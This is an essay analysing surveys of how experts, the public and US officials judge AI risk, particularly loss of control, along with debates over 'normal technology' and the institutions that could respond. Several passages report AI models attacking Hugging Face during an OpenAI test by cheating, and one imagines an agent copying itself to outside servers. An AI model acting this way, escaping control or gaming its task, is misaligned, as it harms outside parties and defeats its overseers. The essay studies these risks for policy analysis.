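An expert and a layperson could agree completely about the risk and benefit of an AI system and still reach opposite verdicts on it. Say both rate its benefit at 0.3 and its risk at 0.8, on a scale from −1 to +1. If the layperson subtracts half of the risk from the benefit, the result is 0.3 − 0.40 = −0.10. If the expert subtracts a third, the result is 0.3 − 0.27 = +0.03. More information about the size of the risk would not resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about that.

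This would be an important result, since it would mean that better communication could not close the gap. But the example uses only the ratio between the weights. The equations that the researchers fitted to their data also contain a baseline, which is the verdict of someone whose ratings of risk and benefit are both neutral. The public's baseline was not reliably different from zero. The experts' baseline was −0.101, so they started from a slightly negative view of AI. With the full equations, the example comes out like this:

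- **Public:** (0.703 × 0.3) − (0.361 × 0.8) = −0.08
- **Experts:** −0.101 + (0.623 × 0.3) − (0.195 × 0.8) = −0.07

The public's and experts' verdicts are now practically the same, but the public's vary more with perceived risk. The equations predict that people who rate the risk at 0.8 will give lower verdicts than people who rate it at 0.2, by 0.22 among the public and 0.12 among experts.

Even this difference depends on what the researchers compare. The equations above compare people, relating each person's average risk rating to that person's average verdict. In an appendix, Brauner and colleagues compare scenarios instead, relating each scenario's average risk rating to its average verdict. There, the weight on risk is almost the same for the public (0.504) and the experts (0.483), so experts marked risky scenarios down about as heavily as the public did, though they gave somewhat more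 weight to benefit. Losing control of AI is a scenario, so the appendix seems the better guide to how experts would judge it, and it offers little support for the idea that they dismiss such risks.

The researchers have since summarised their findings more cautiously. The abstract of the August 2025 revision, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, drops the fractions and says only that experts give risk less weight relative to benefit than the public does. A peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026. Anyone who quotes "half" and "a third" should add that these fractions describe differences between people and leave out the experts' more pessimistic starting point.

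### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the best-known explanation of why experts and the public disagree about risk. Much of the early work concerned nuclear power. In an American study that Slovic described in 1987, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings, unlike the public's, followed the number of people each activity was likely to kill in a year.

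Slovic found that laypeople also responded to other qualities of a hazard, which he grouped under dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a hazard that could kill many at once, that they cannot control, that they did not choose, or whose risks and benefits are unfairly shared. Unfamiliar hazards are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. This account differs from the deficit model because people who know how few deaths a technology causes may still object that nobody consulted them. It also does not imply that the public always fears more, since experts ranked X-rays as much riskier than the League's members did.

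Losing control of AI has nearly all of these qualities. It is new, it could be catastrophic, hardly anyone chose it, and lack of control is part of its definition. If Slovic's account explains the gap between the public and experts, the public should fear losing control of AI more than familiar dangers, and the gap should be widest for this risk.

The surveys do not fit this prediction well. A Quinnipiac University poll found that more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents, although malicious people are a much more familiar danger. In Pew's surveys, the specific worry that most divided the public and experts was job loss, with a gap of 31 percentage points. Losing a job to a machine is unwelcome and usually involuntary, but it is a familiar risk that is easy to understand.

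Unfamiliarity with AI is a particularly weak explanation for the public's fear. Fortune reports that people under 30 expressed more concern in the September 2026 poll than people aged 60 or over, even though AP-NORC has found that young adults lead in adopting AI. Knowing more about AI does not necessarily reduce fear either. Brauner and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. They also cite a study from the same year by Novozhilova and others, in which people more familiar with AI tended to trust it more. People can trust a tool for everyday tasks and still worry about where the technology is heading.

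Lack of choice explains the gap no better, at least on Pew's figures, because experts were as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives.

A 1994 finding by Alhakami and Slovic, from the same line of research, fits better. People who consider a technology useful also tend to consider it safe, although useful technologies can be very dangerous. This is likely because a general feeling for or against the technology shapes both judgments. Brauner and colleagues found this pattern among both the public and experts, but it was much stronger among the public, with a correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit of −0.64, compared with −0.30 for experts. Experts were more likely than the public to rate AI as both useful and risky.

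A general dislike of AI could explain some of the alarm in the polls. Someone who dislikes AI because it threatens her work may say yes when a pollster asks whether it threatens human survival, and yes again when asked about machines acting on their own. Her answers would be sincere, but both would express the same dislike. Part of what looks like fear of losing control may therefore be resentment about jobs or distrust of technology companies.

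### Who gains and who bears the cost

A rival explanation, which doesn't depend on any special psychology, is that experts expect to gain more from AI than the public does. AI experts have good jobs because of AI. In Pew's surveys, 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit them personally than to harm them, and 15% expected harm. Among the public, 24% expected benefit and 43% expected harm. If both groups are roughly right about their own prospects, they can disagree about whether AI is a good thing without either being mistaken.

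This explanation fits the specific worries in Pew's surveys better than dread does. Experts worry much less than the public about harms that mostly fall on people outside AI, such as job losses. The gap almost disappears for harms that can affect anyone, such as false information. The explanation fits loss of human connection less well. Experts have friends and families too, yet only 37% of them worried about it, compared with 57% of the public.

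AI experts' confidence in companies differs by where they work. Pew Research Center found that 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts at universities and 59% of the public. Both groups of experts know a lot about AI, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why those at universities were about as doubtful as the public. The difference isn't because company experts are more trusting in general, since both groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate.

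However, this does not prove that a company salary changes anyone's mind, because researchers who distrust companies may choose to work at universities. The whole profession may be self-selected in a similar way. People who think AI will do great harm have less reason to make a career in it, unless they work on safety, so experts may have been optimists before they became experts. This selection would produce Pew's results even if expertise and money had no effect on opinion.

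Distrust is at least a large part of what the public feels. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Keeping AI "under human control" is not much comfort to people who distrust these leaders if the leaders are the ones in control. This distrust also helps explain why more people worried about human misuse of AI than about autonomous agents.

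Asking experts and the public about loss of control would be a good test of the two explanations. A system that nobody could stop would endanger its developers along with everyone else, so if experts worry less than the public mainly because they escape the harms of AI, the gap should almost vanish on this question, as it does for false information. If dread is the main cause, the gap should be at its widest. In the German study, the public rated the darkest scenarios more negatively than the academics did, which weakly supports dread as the main cause. But only about 25 academics rated each scenario, too few to settle the matter, and neither Pew's surveys nor the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polls included a question about loss of control for a large sample of experts.

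Events in 2026 have complicated the simple version of the rival explanation. Fortune reported in October that even leaders of the companies developing frontier AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. These leaders stand to gain most from AI, yet they were asking for roughly what 64% of Americans seemed to want. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The leaders' interests may still play a part, since a slowdown that binds every competitor hurts a company much less than stopping alone.

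## The view that researchers and the public mostly share ordinary worries

In Pew's surveys, experts and the American public were about equally worried about bias and false information. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), argue more broadly in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that most researchers and most citizens worry about misinformation, jobs and people misusing AI. They argue that public debate exaggerates the distance between the groups because a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate it. They base this on a survey that they believe is the largest of AI researchers so far. They had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the public's.

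### What the researchers wrote

The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They give the response rate as 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. Only 5,318 finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260, or about 4.3% of those invited. Of those 4,260, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or the public sector.

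The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues received 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The table shows the four most common worries and five others about control.

| Greatest worry | Share of answers | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People using AI to do harm on purpose |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
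| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Uncritical use | 3.0% | Blind trust in AI or careless use of it |
| Human in the loop | 1.9% | Too little human oversight of AI decisions |
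| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

The UCL team emphasise the 3% who named existential risk, calling this result a corrective to the attention that AI safety research gives to long-term, speculative dangers. But existential risk is narrower than loss of control, and the other four worries in the lower part of the table also relate to control. For example, passive loss of control begins with blind trust in AI, which the team count as a worry about users. Together, the five categories make up at most 13.3% of answers, since some answers may have had more than one of these labels. Malicious use and misuse together make up at most 20.5%. Control was therefore the less common worry, by a ratio of about two to three, compared with one to six if only existential risk is counted.

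O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have had something modest in mind. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second.

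### What the public shares with them

The team took the public's views from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of people in the UK, and gave researchers the same list of possible harms. Both groups most often chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social contact.

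Researchers and the public agreed much less about benefits. Among researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI matched or outweighed the risks, compared with 57% of the public. Thirty-six percent of the public did not think AI could have any positive impact on people's lives, and fewer than 1% of researchers agreed.

The comparison is rough, as O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one. They found no substantial difference in the answers of researchers based in the UK. A bigger limitation is that agreement about the order of harms doesn't mean equal worry. Two people can both rank cybercrime third even if one worries about it often and the other hardly thinks about it.

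Still, the pattern fits other evidence. The UCL paper cites a survey by Bao and others in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. The German study found the same tendency among its academics. Researchers seem to differ from the public more over the benefits they expect from AI than over its risks.

Researchers and the British public disagreed on at least one issue that matters for control. Researchers cared less about whether an AI system can explain its decisions. An official who has to check such decisions would probably side with the public.

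### AI as normal technology

The UCL team take the word "normal" from *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The two researchers use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge of them. They expect AI to become far more capable, and their case does not depend on progress stopping. The computer scientist Cal Newport is more sceptical. He argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build superintelligent AI.

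Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about loss of control depends on distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. The worry is that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. Someone who thinks very capable systems will inevitably gain power has to make sure those systems have the right goals, a task known as alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

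They would do this mostly with methods that engineers already use and that don't depend on the system having good intentions. Under the principle of least privilege, for example, a system has access only to what its task requires. An agent that pays a hospital's invoices could read the invoices and propose payments, but not open patient records or change its own spending limit. A circuit breaker would halt the agent if payments passed a set amount in an hour.

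They are sceptical about having a person approve every decision, because that person either becomes a rubber stamp or makes the system so slow that a less careful competitor wins. This is the same process that leads to passive loss of control, and they take it seriously. They propose auditing systems regularly and calling in people when something unusual happens. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

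Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They think it is similar to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements could settle which. With this kind of uncertainty, new observations ought to count for a lot.

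They also expect the risk to be low because organisations try out a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot that took "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible" literally might steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 challenges this reasoning. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that it happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models misbehaved at the trial stage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the trial itself harmed an outside company. Their essay places AI's risks mainly in deployment, the use of finished systems, whereas this harm occurred during development.

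Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and the immediate damage was limited. This gives some support for relying on defences outside the model. Booth says similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done much more damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since kept the framework but made its conditions clearer. In May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) separated their argument about jobs from their argument about danger. Companies take years to reorganise around a new technology, which protects workers for a while, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for that. Against misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, which means preparing society to prevent and absorb damage. They did not discuss escaped agents in that argument, but the same point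 applies because an agent that breaks out of a test can act without waiting for companies to adopt it.

In a July conference speech, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. He said people should take that possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it. By November, he and two colleagues were founding a research organisation to measure progress towards it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They describe alignment as one of a broad set of defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the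 agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

The disagreement with people who expect superintelligence soon is therefore narrower than it looks. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years, agreed that AI will mostly behave like a normal tool until strong AGI emerges, if it does. The two sides also share many policy priorities, but they disagree about AI's long-term course, which affects whether it makes sense to restrict powerful AI to a few developers. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions, arguing that these would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same failures. They concede that their alternative, which includes openly available models, could make a superintelligence harder to contain if they are wrong.

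### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who share the UCL team's view add that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. A House of Lords committee also thought that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

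*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks down one version of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In this version, the talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. Each step needs separate evidence. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment doesn't necessarily lead people to neglect present harms.

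In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Each participant read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms such as bias, or about its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

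The items about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and did not change reliably in the third.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for the large number of comparisons. The third experiment had more participants and found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a better summary than their title.

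Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This supports the UCL team's picture of the public. Oddly, participants rated the impact of the two about equally, although the question asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened. Some may have given extinction a lower rating because they didn't believe it would happen.

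The experiments offer only modest support for the idea that prominent voices shape opinion. Five news items moved people's views of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, and it is unclear how long the change lasted. The UCL survey cannot test this part of the team's argument because it did not measure what respondents had read or heard.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Someone filling in rating scales can mark every danger high, whereas a parliamentary committee with ten sessions a year has to leave things out. Some people who worry about extinction therefore go too far when they take the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, as the post *Worries about AI are usually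 complements not substitutes* does. In Britain, ControlAI met ministers too rarely for those meetings to have crowded out other subjects, though warnings about extinction may have reached ministers by other routes, including from the companies.

The incidents of 2026 have revived the complaint. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, as they seem to do about once a year. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that if investigators treat the attack as the act of a rogue agent, they may neglect what OpenAI's managers decided and how its engineers built the test, and so help the company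 prepare its defence.

This is a good reason to be careful with the word "rogue", but not a reason to reject the concept of loss of control. Developers can lose control of a system and still be responsible for it, just as a zoo is responsible when its tiger escapes. In the UCL survey, two-thirds of researchers thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects.

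### Objections to the survey, and the replies

Asking people about their greatest worry measures their priorities, which can differ a great deal from how likely they think each risk is. A researcher could think there was a 10% chance of losing control of AI and still answer "misinformation", because misinformation is already here.

O'Donovan and colleagues answer part of this by criticising the AI Impacts surveys, which asked researchers for the probability of human extinction. They say the surveys treat respondents as having special knowledge of the future and hide their uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise hold that nobody has the past cases or precise models that such estimates need. These are reasons not to ask for a probability, but the 3% still isn't evidence that researchers consider extinction unlikely. O'Donovan's team would probably reply that policymakers need to know people's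 priorities, since the team wants policy to concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Asking about priorities works for common harms but is a poor guide to rare disasters, because hardly anyone names a rare disaster as their greatest worry until one has happened.

The survey also reached few of the people who build the most capable models. At most 23% of respondents worked in industry, a figure that includes the public sector and companies of every kind, and the published results do not separate out frontier developers. The team says that people with a financial or political stake in a technology deserve some scepticism, and that ordinary researchers get too little hearing. One of the survey's findings may support that scepticism, since respondents at companies were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI. The team also warns that company secrecy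 could make researchers harder to reach in future.

This objection matters less for claims about what AI researchers in general worry about, since a mostly academic sample is reasonable for that, apart from the low response rate. But such a sample is much weaker evidence about whether people can control frontier models, because most academics never see those models before release. The UCL team argue that uncertainty is greatest among those closest to a technology, but the people closest to frontier AI work at a handful of companies. Some of them have since warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

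Finally, the evidence is old: researchers answered in the summer of 2024, the public survey was from 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments ended in June 2024. All of this came before AI agents were widely used and two years before the attack on Hugging Face. The UCL paper appeared in March 2026, also before the attack, so it doesn't respond to it. A likely response is that the attack was an ordinary failure with a dramatic name. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, took roughly that position in an interview for Stokel-Walker's (2026) *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had done so by cheating.

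Woodward's description may be accurate, but loss of control depends on whether people could stop or undo what the system did, not on whether it rebelled or merely cheated. Newer evidence about the public favours the UCL view, since misuse still worried more Americans than autonomous agents did in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll. The researchers answered in 2024, so it is unclear whether their priorities have also stayed the same.

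## The view that officials see the risk but cannot act on it

In September 2026, IST published a survey of American national security practitioners whose conclusion was quite different from its earlier claim that policymakers lack awareness. Philip Reiner and Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, argue in the foreword that these practitioners have already judged AI largely correctly, but that their institutions have not acted on that judgment. They call this "gap between judgment and action" the finding that underlies all the others. If they are right, another briefing on how AI models work would change little, because what officials lack is procedures, staff and authority.

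### Who answered the survey

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Most of them had worked in the executive branch, and 17% had worked in or for Congress. More than 93% of respondents had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy. The questionnaire had over 70 questions, and the researchers offered $150 to each person who finished it.

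Few researchers have reached people like these. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said at its launch that her organisation had found the group very difficult to recruit (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers are not a reaction to it.

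However, this was a convenience sample. IST recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and it acknowledges that the sample probably over-represents people who think AI is an important policy issue. Reiner and Shanahan write that they chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction, but size can't correct this bias, because even a thousand people from the same networks would lean the same way.

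The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, funded the survey. It also published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its involvement is a reason to compare the headlines with the numbers, though it does not make the answers wrong.

### How likely respondents thought it was

Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so the median does not represent a consensus.

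Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The figures do not support this, because at least half of respondents put the chance at one in three or lower. In its press release, the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that 33% of respondents expected the event, which mistakes a probability for a share of people. The press release also describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The full report omits that condition when it gives the result, so an agent that escaped for a week could count.

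Respondents thought mass death much less likely. About a quarter (26%) saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put it lower, typically between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore have been thinking of a loss of control that most people would survive, and perhaps one that people could reverse.

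Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Only 5% were very confident. The median respondent expected such AI by 2032, which leaves little time to build institutions that can respond without a warning.

### Comparing the risk with what respondents would accept

IST's main result on risk tolerance compares each respondent's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance they would accept. Both answers were ranges, such as 1% to 5%.

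Only 56 people gave a definite answer to both questions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report percentages, from which it is possible to work out the number of people in each row:

| Estimated risk compared with the respondent's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Below the limit | 22 | 39% | 20% |
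| No definite answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The top two rows total 34 people, or 61% of the 56, which is the majority in IST's headline. Among all 111 respondents, the share would be 31% if none of the other 55 had placed the risk at or above their limits, and 80% if all of them had. For a majority of all 111 to hold this view, at least 22 of the 55 would have to share it.

That may well be so, but many of the 55 probably have no such view. Among respondents, 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit. People without a limit can't think the risk exceeds it, so counting them on either side would misrepresent them.

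The 61% includes the 16% who chose the same range for both questions, some of whom may find the risk tolerable. Someone who chose "1% to 5%" twice, for example, might think the risk is 2% and be prepared to accept 4%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues go further and write that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their personal threshold, but by their own figures 45% of those who answered both questions believed this.

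While 35% of respondents set their limit below a 1% chance of catastrophe, 12% would accept a chance of 20% or more. Two officials could therefore agree on the risk and still want opposite things, and no institution could act on both their judgments.

### What stops institutions from acting

When IST asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% of respondents chose the speed of response, 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% chose coordination between government and business. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. The question covered AI threats in general, and respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat. But their written comments on loss of control described a similar problem, that the government has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign.

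Suppose a laboratory tells the government that one of its AI agents has copied itself to outside servers. The official who takes the call wants to know whether this is true, but her department can't test the model. She then has to decide whether the event is serious enough for emergency measures. IST has proposed alert levels for this purpose, but nobody has agreed on a threshold. She also has to find someone with the legal authority to order a shutdown. Even if she fully understands the danger, this could take days.

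OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. One of Congress's early responses was to ask the company for its own account, in a briefing request that a House subcommittee on cybersecurity made public on 3 August.

Respondents thought the government depends on industry because it lacks technical staff and independent tests. Without them, officials cannot tell whether a company is exaggerating what its model can do in order to sell it, or playing down a danger to avoid regulation. One respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality." Others worried that companies would use this dependence to shape policy in their own interest.

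Dependence on industry can cause inaction even when companies are honest. An official who doubts a company's claim that its model is safe has no evidence to dispute it. If a company says its model is dangerous, a sceptic can dismiss the warning as advertising, as some British parliamentarians did when García Martínez briefed them. Independent testing would help in both cases, which may be why respondents rated testing as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risk.

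Congress had its own office of technical advisers until 1995, when it lost them under Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild the office. With new advisers, members would no longer have to rely on developers to explain what had happened, though no one would gain the power to shut down a model.

Some remedies require no expertise in AI. Some respondents expected poor ordinary cybersecurity to make loss of control more likely, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they saw the difficulty as deploying existing defences widely enough. Other obstacles are technical. Of 42 survey respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, while 28% were somewhat confident and 48% said it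 depended entirely on how the system was built. A government might therefore be unable to act in time even if it had every legal power it wanted.

### Which officials see the risk

The survey does not show that officials in general recognise the risk. Almost all the respondents worked on AI policy in some way, and many complained that their colleagues did not understand it. They said that the security establishment underestimates how quickly AI is improving (one wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI") and that senior officials lack technical knowledge.

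IST's working group had said something similar about policymakers, but many of the people saying it now have worked in government. This makes the two views easier to reconcile. Specialists in government see the risk but lack the authority to act alone, and many of the people above them may not see it. If so, the gap Reiner and Shanahan describe between judgment and action is partly a difference in awareness between specialists and their superiors.

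A minority of the specialists thought that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence were a poor basis for policy, and some suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investment. Twenty respondents said that AI would never progress from human-level ability to superintelligence. One complained that leaders had focused too much on risk and so held back innovation.

Some respondents who rejected the concepts were still worried about AI. One thought that people were greatly overestimating the returns from current AI and greatly underestimating its dangers. Another opposed any government use of AI for national security decisions because it was too unreliable. Both would probably support stricter controls on AI without expecting it to become superintelligent.

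Respondents were also divided over what to do. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. This weakens the foreword's argument, which assumes a shared judgment that institutions fail to carry out. Respondents agreed much more on narrower questions. Nearly all (96%) said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a provision barring AI from decisions to launch them. The committee was not responding to the survey, and its approval did not make the provision law. Still, the approval suggests that Congress finds it easier to act on a specific prohibition than on a general sense of danger.

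### Unable or unwilling

Members of Congress had begun to doubt their own institution before the summer's incidents. At a House subcommittee discussion in April 2026, the Republican Eli Crane asked the invited experts whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). In an April survey, only 11% of congressional staff thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

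In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a pause in the development of advanced AI and a special committee on the subject.

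Some of what followed fits the view that officials cannot act. The House had four working days left before the November elections. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that responsibility for AI was spread across committees that deal with security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which rarely act together. A special committee might have helped, but some members privately resented the idea because it could take work away from existing committees. One senior Democrat liked the idea because their own staff would not have to spend time learning about AI.

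But the most powerful people in Washington had chosen not to act. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race with China, eNCA reported. Johnson decides what the House votes on, so a lack of procedures does not explain his choice. The senior Democrat who welcomed a special committee also told Solender that Coxon was simply wrong.

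The Pentagon made an even plainer choice in its January 2026 AI strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Pentagon weighed the danger that AI systems might not do what people want against the danger of falling behind, and chose speed. A safety researcher may think the choice reckless, but it reflects a high tolerance for risk, not an inability to act.

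If officials can't act, money, staff and clear legal powers should produce action, but if they have decided not to, new powers would go unused until voters, allies or events changed their minds. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said at the survey's launch that someone should work out what the government could do under existing executive policy, because Congress was so slow. His suggestion assumes that at least some of the necessary powers already exist.

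Officials also took some steps. In August, the government introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release, though its details were unclear. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that by 10 September, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a few days later, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

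Some state legislators had already gone further. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). These legislators saw a risk and passed laws about it, which counts against any general claim that officials cannot act and suggests that the obstacles are greatest in Washington.

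### Other surveys of officials

IST's respondents were specialists, so ordinary officeholders are a useful comparison, but the largest surveys of them are now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The surveys used random samples of county, town and township officials, a better method than recruiting through professional networks. The questions covered subjects such as surveillance, jobs and war, but not loss of control.

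Just over half of these local officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their governments would have to make any in the next few years. Yet their support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. These results fit the view that policymakers lack knowledge better than the view that they know enough but cannot act.

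British evidence from the same period is similar. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that in June 2023 only 23% of members of Parliament felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

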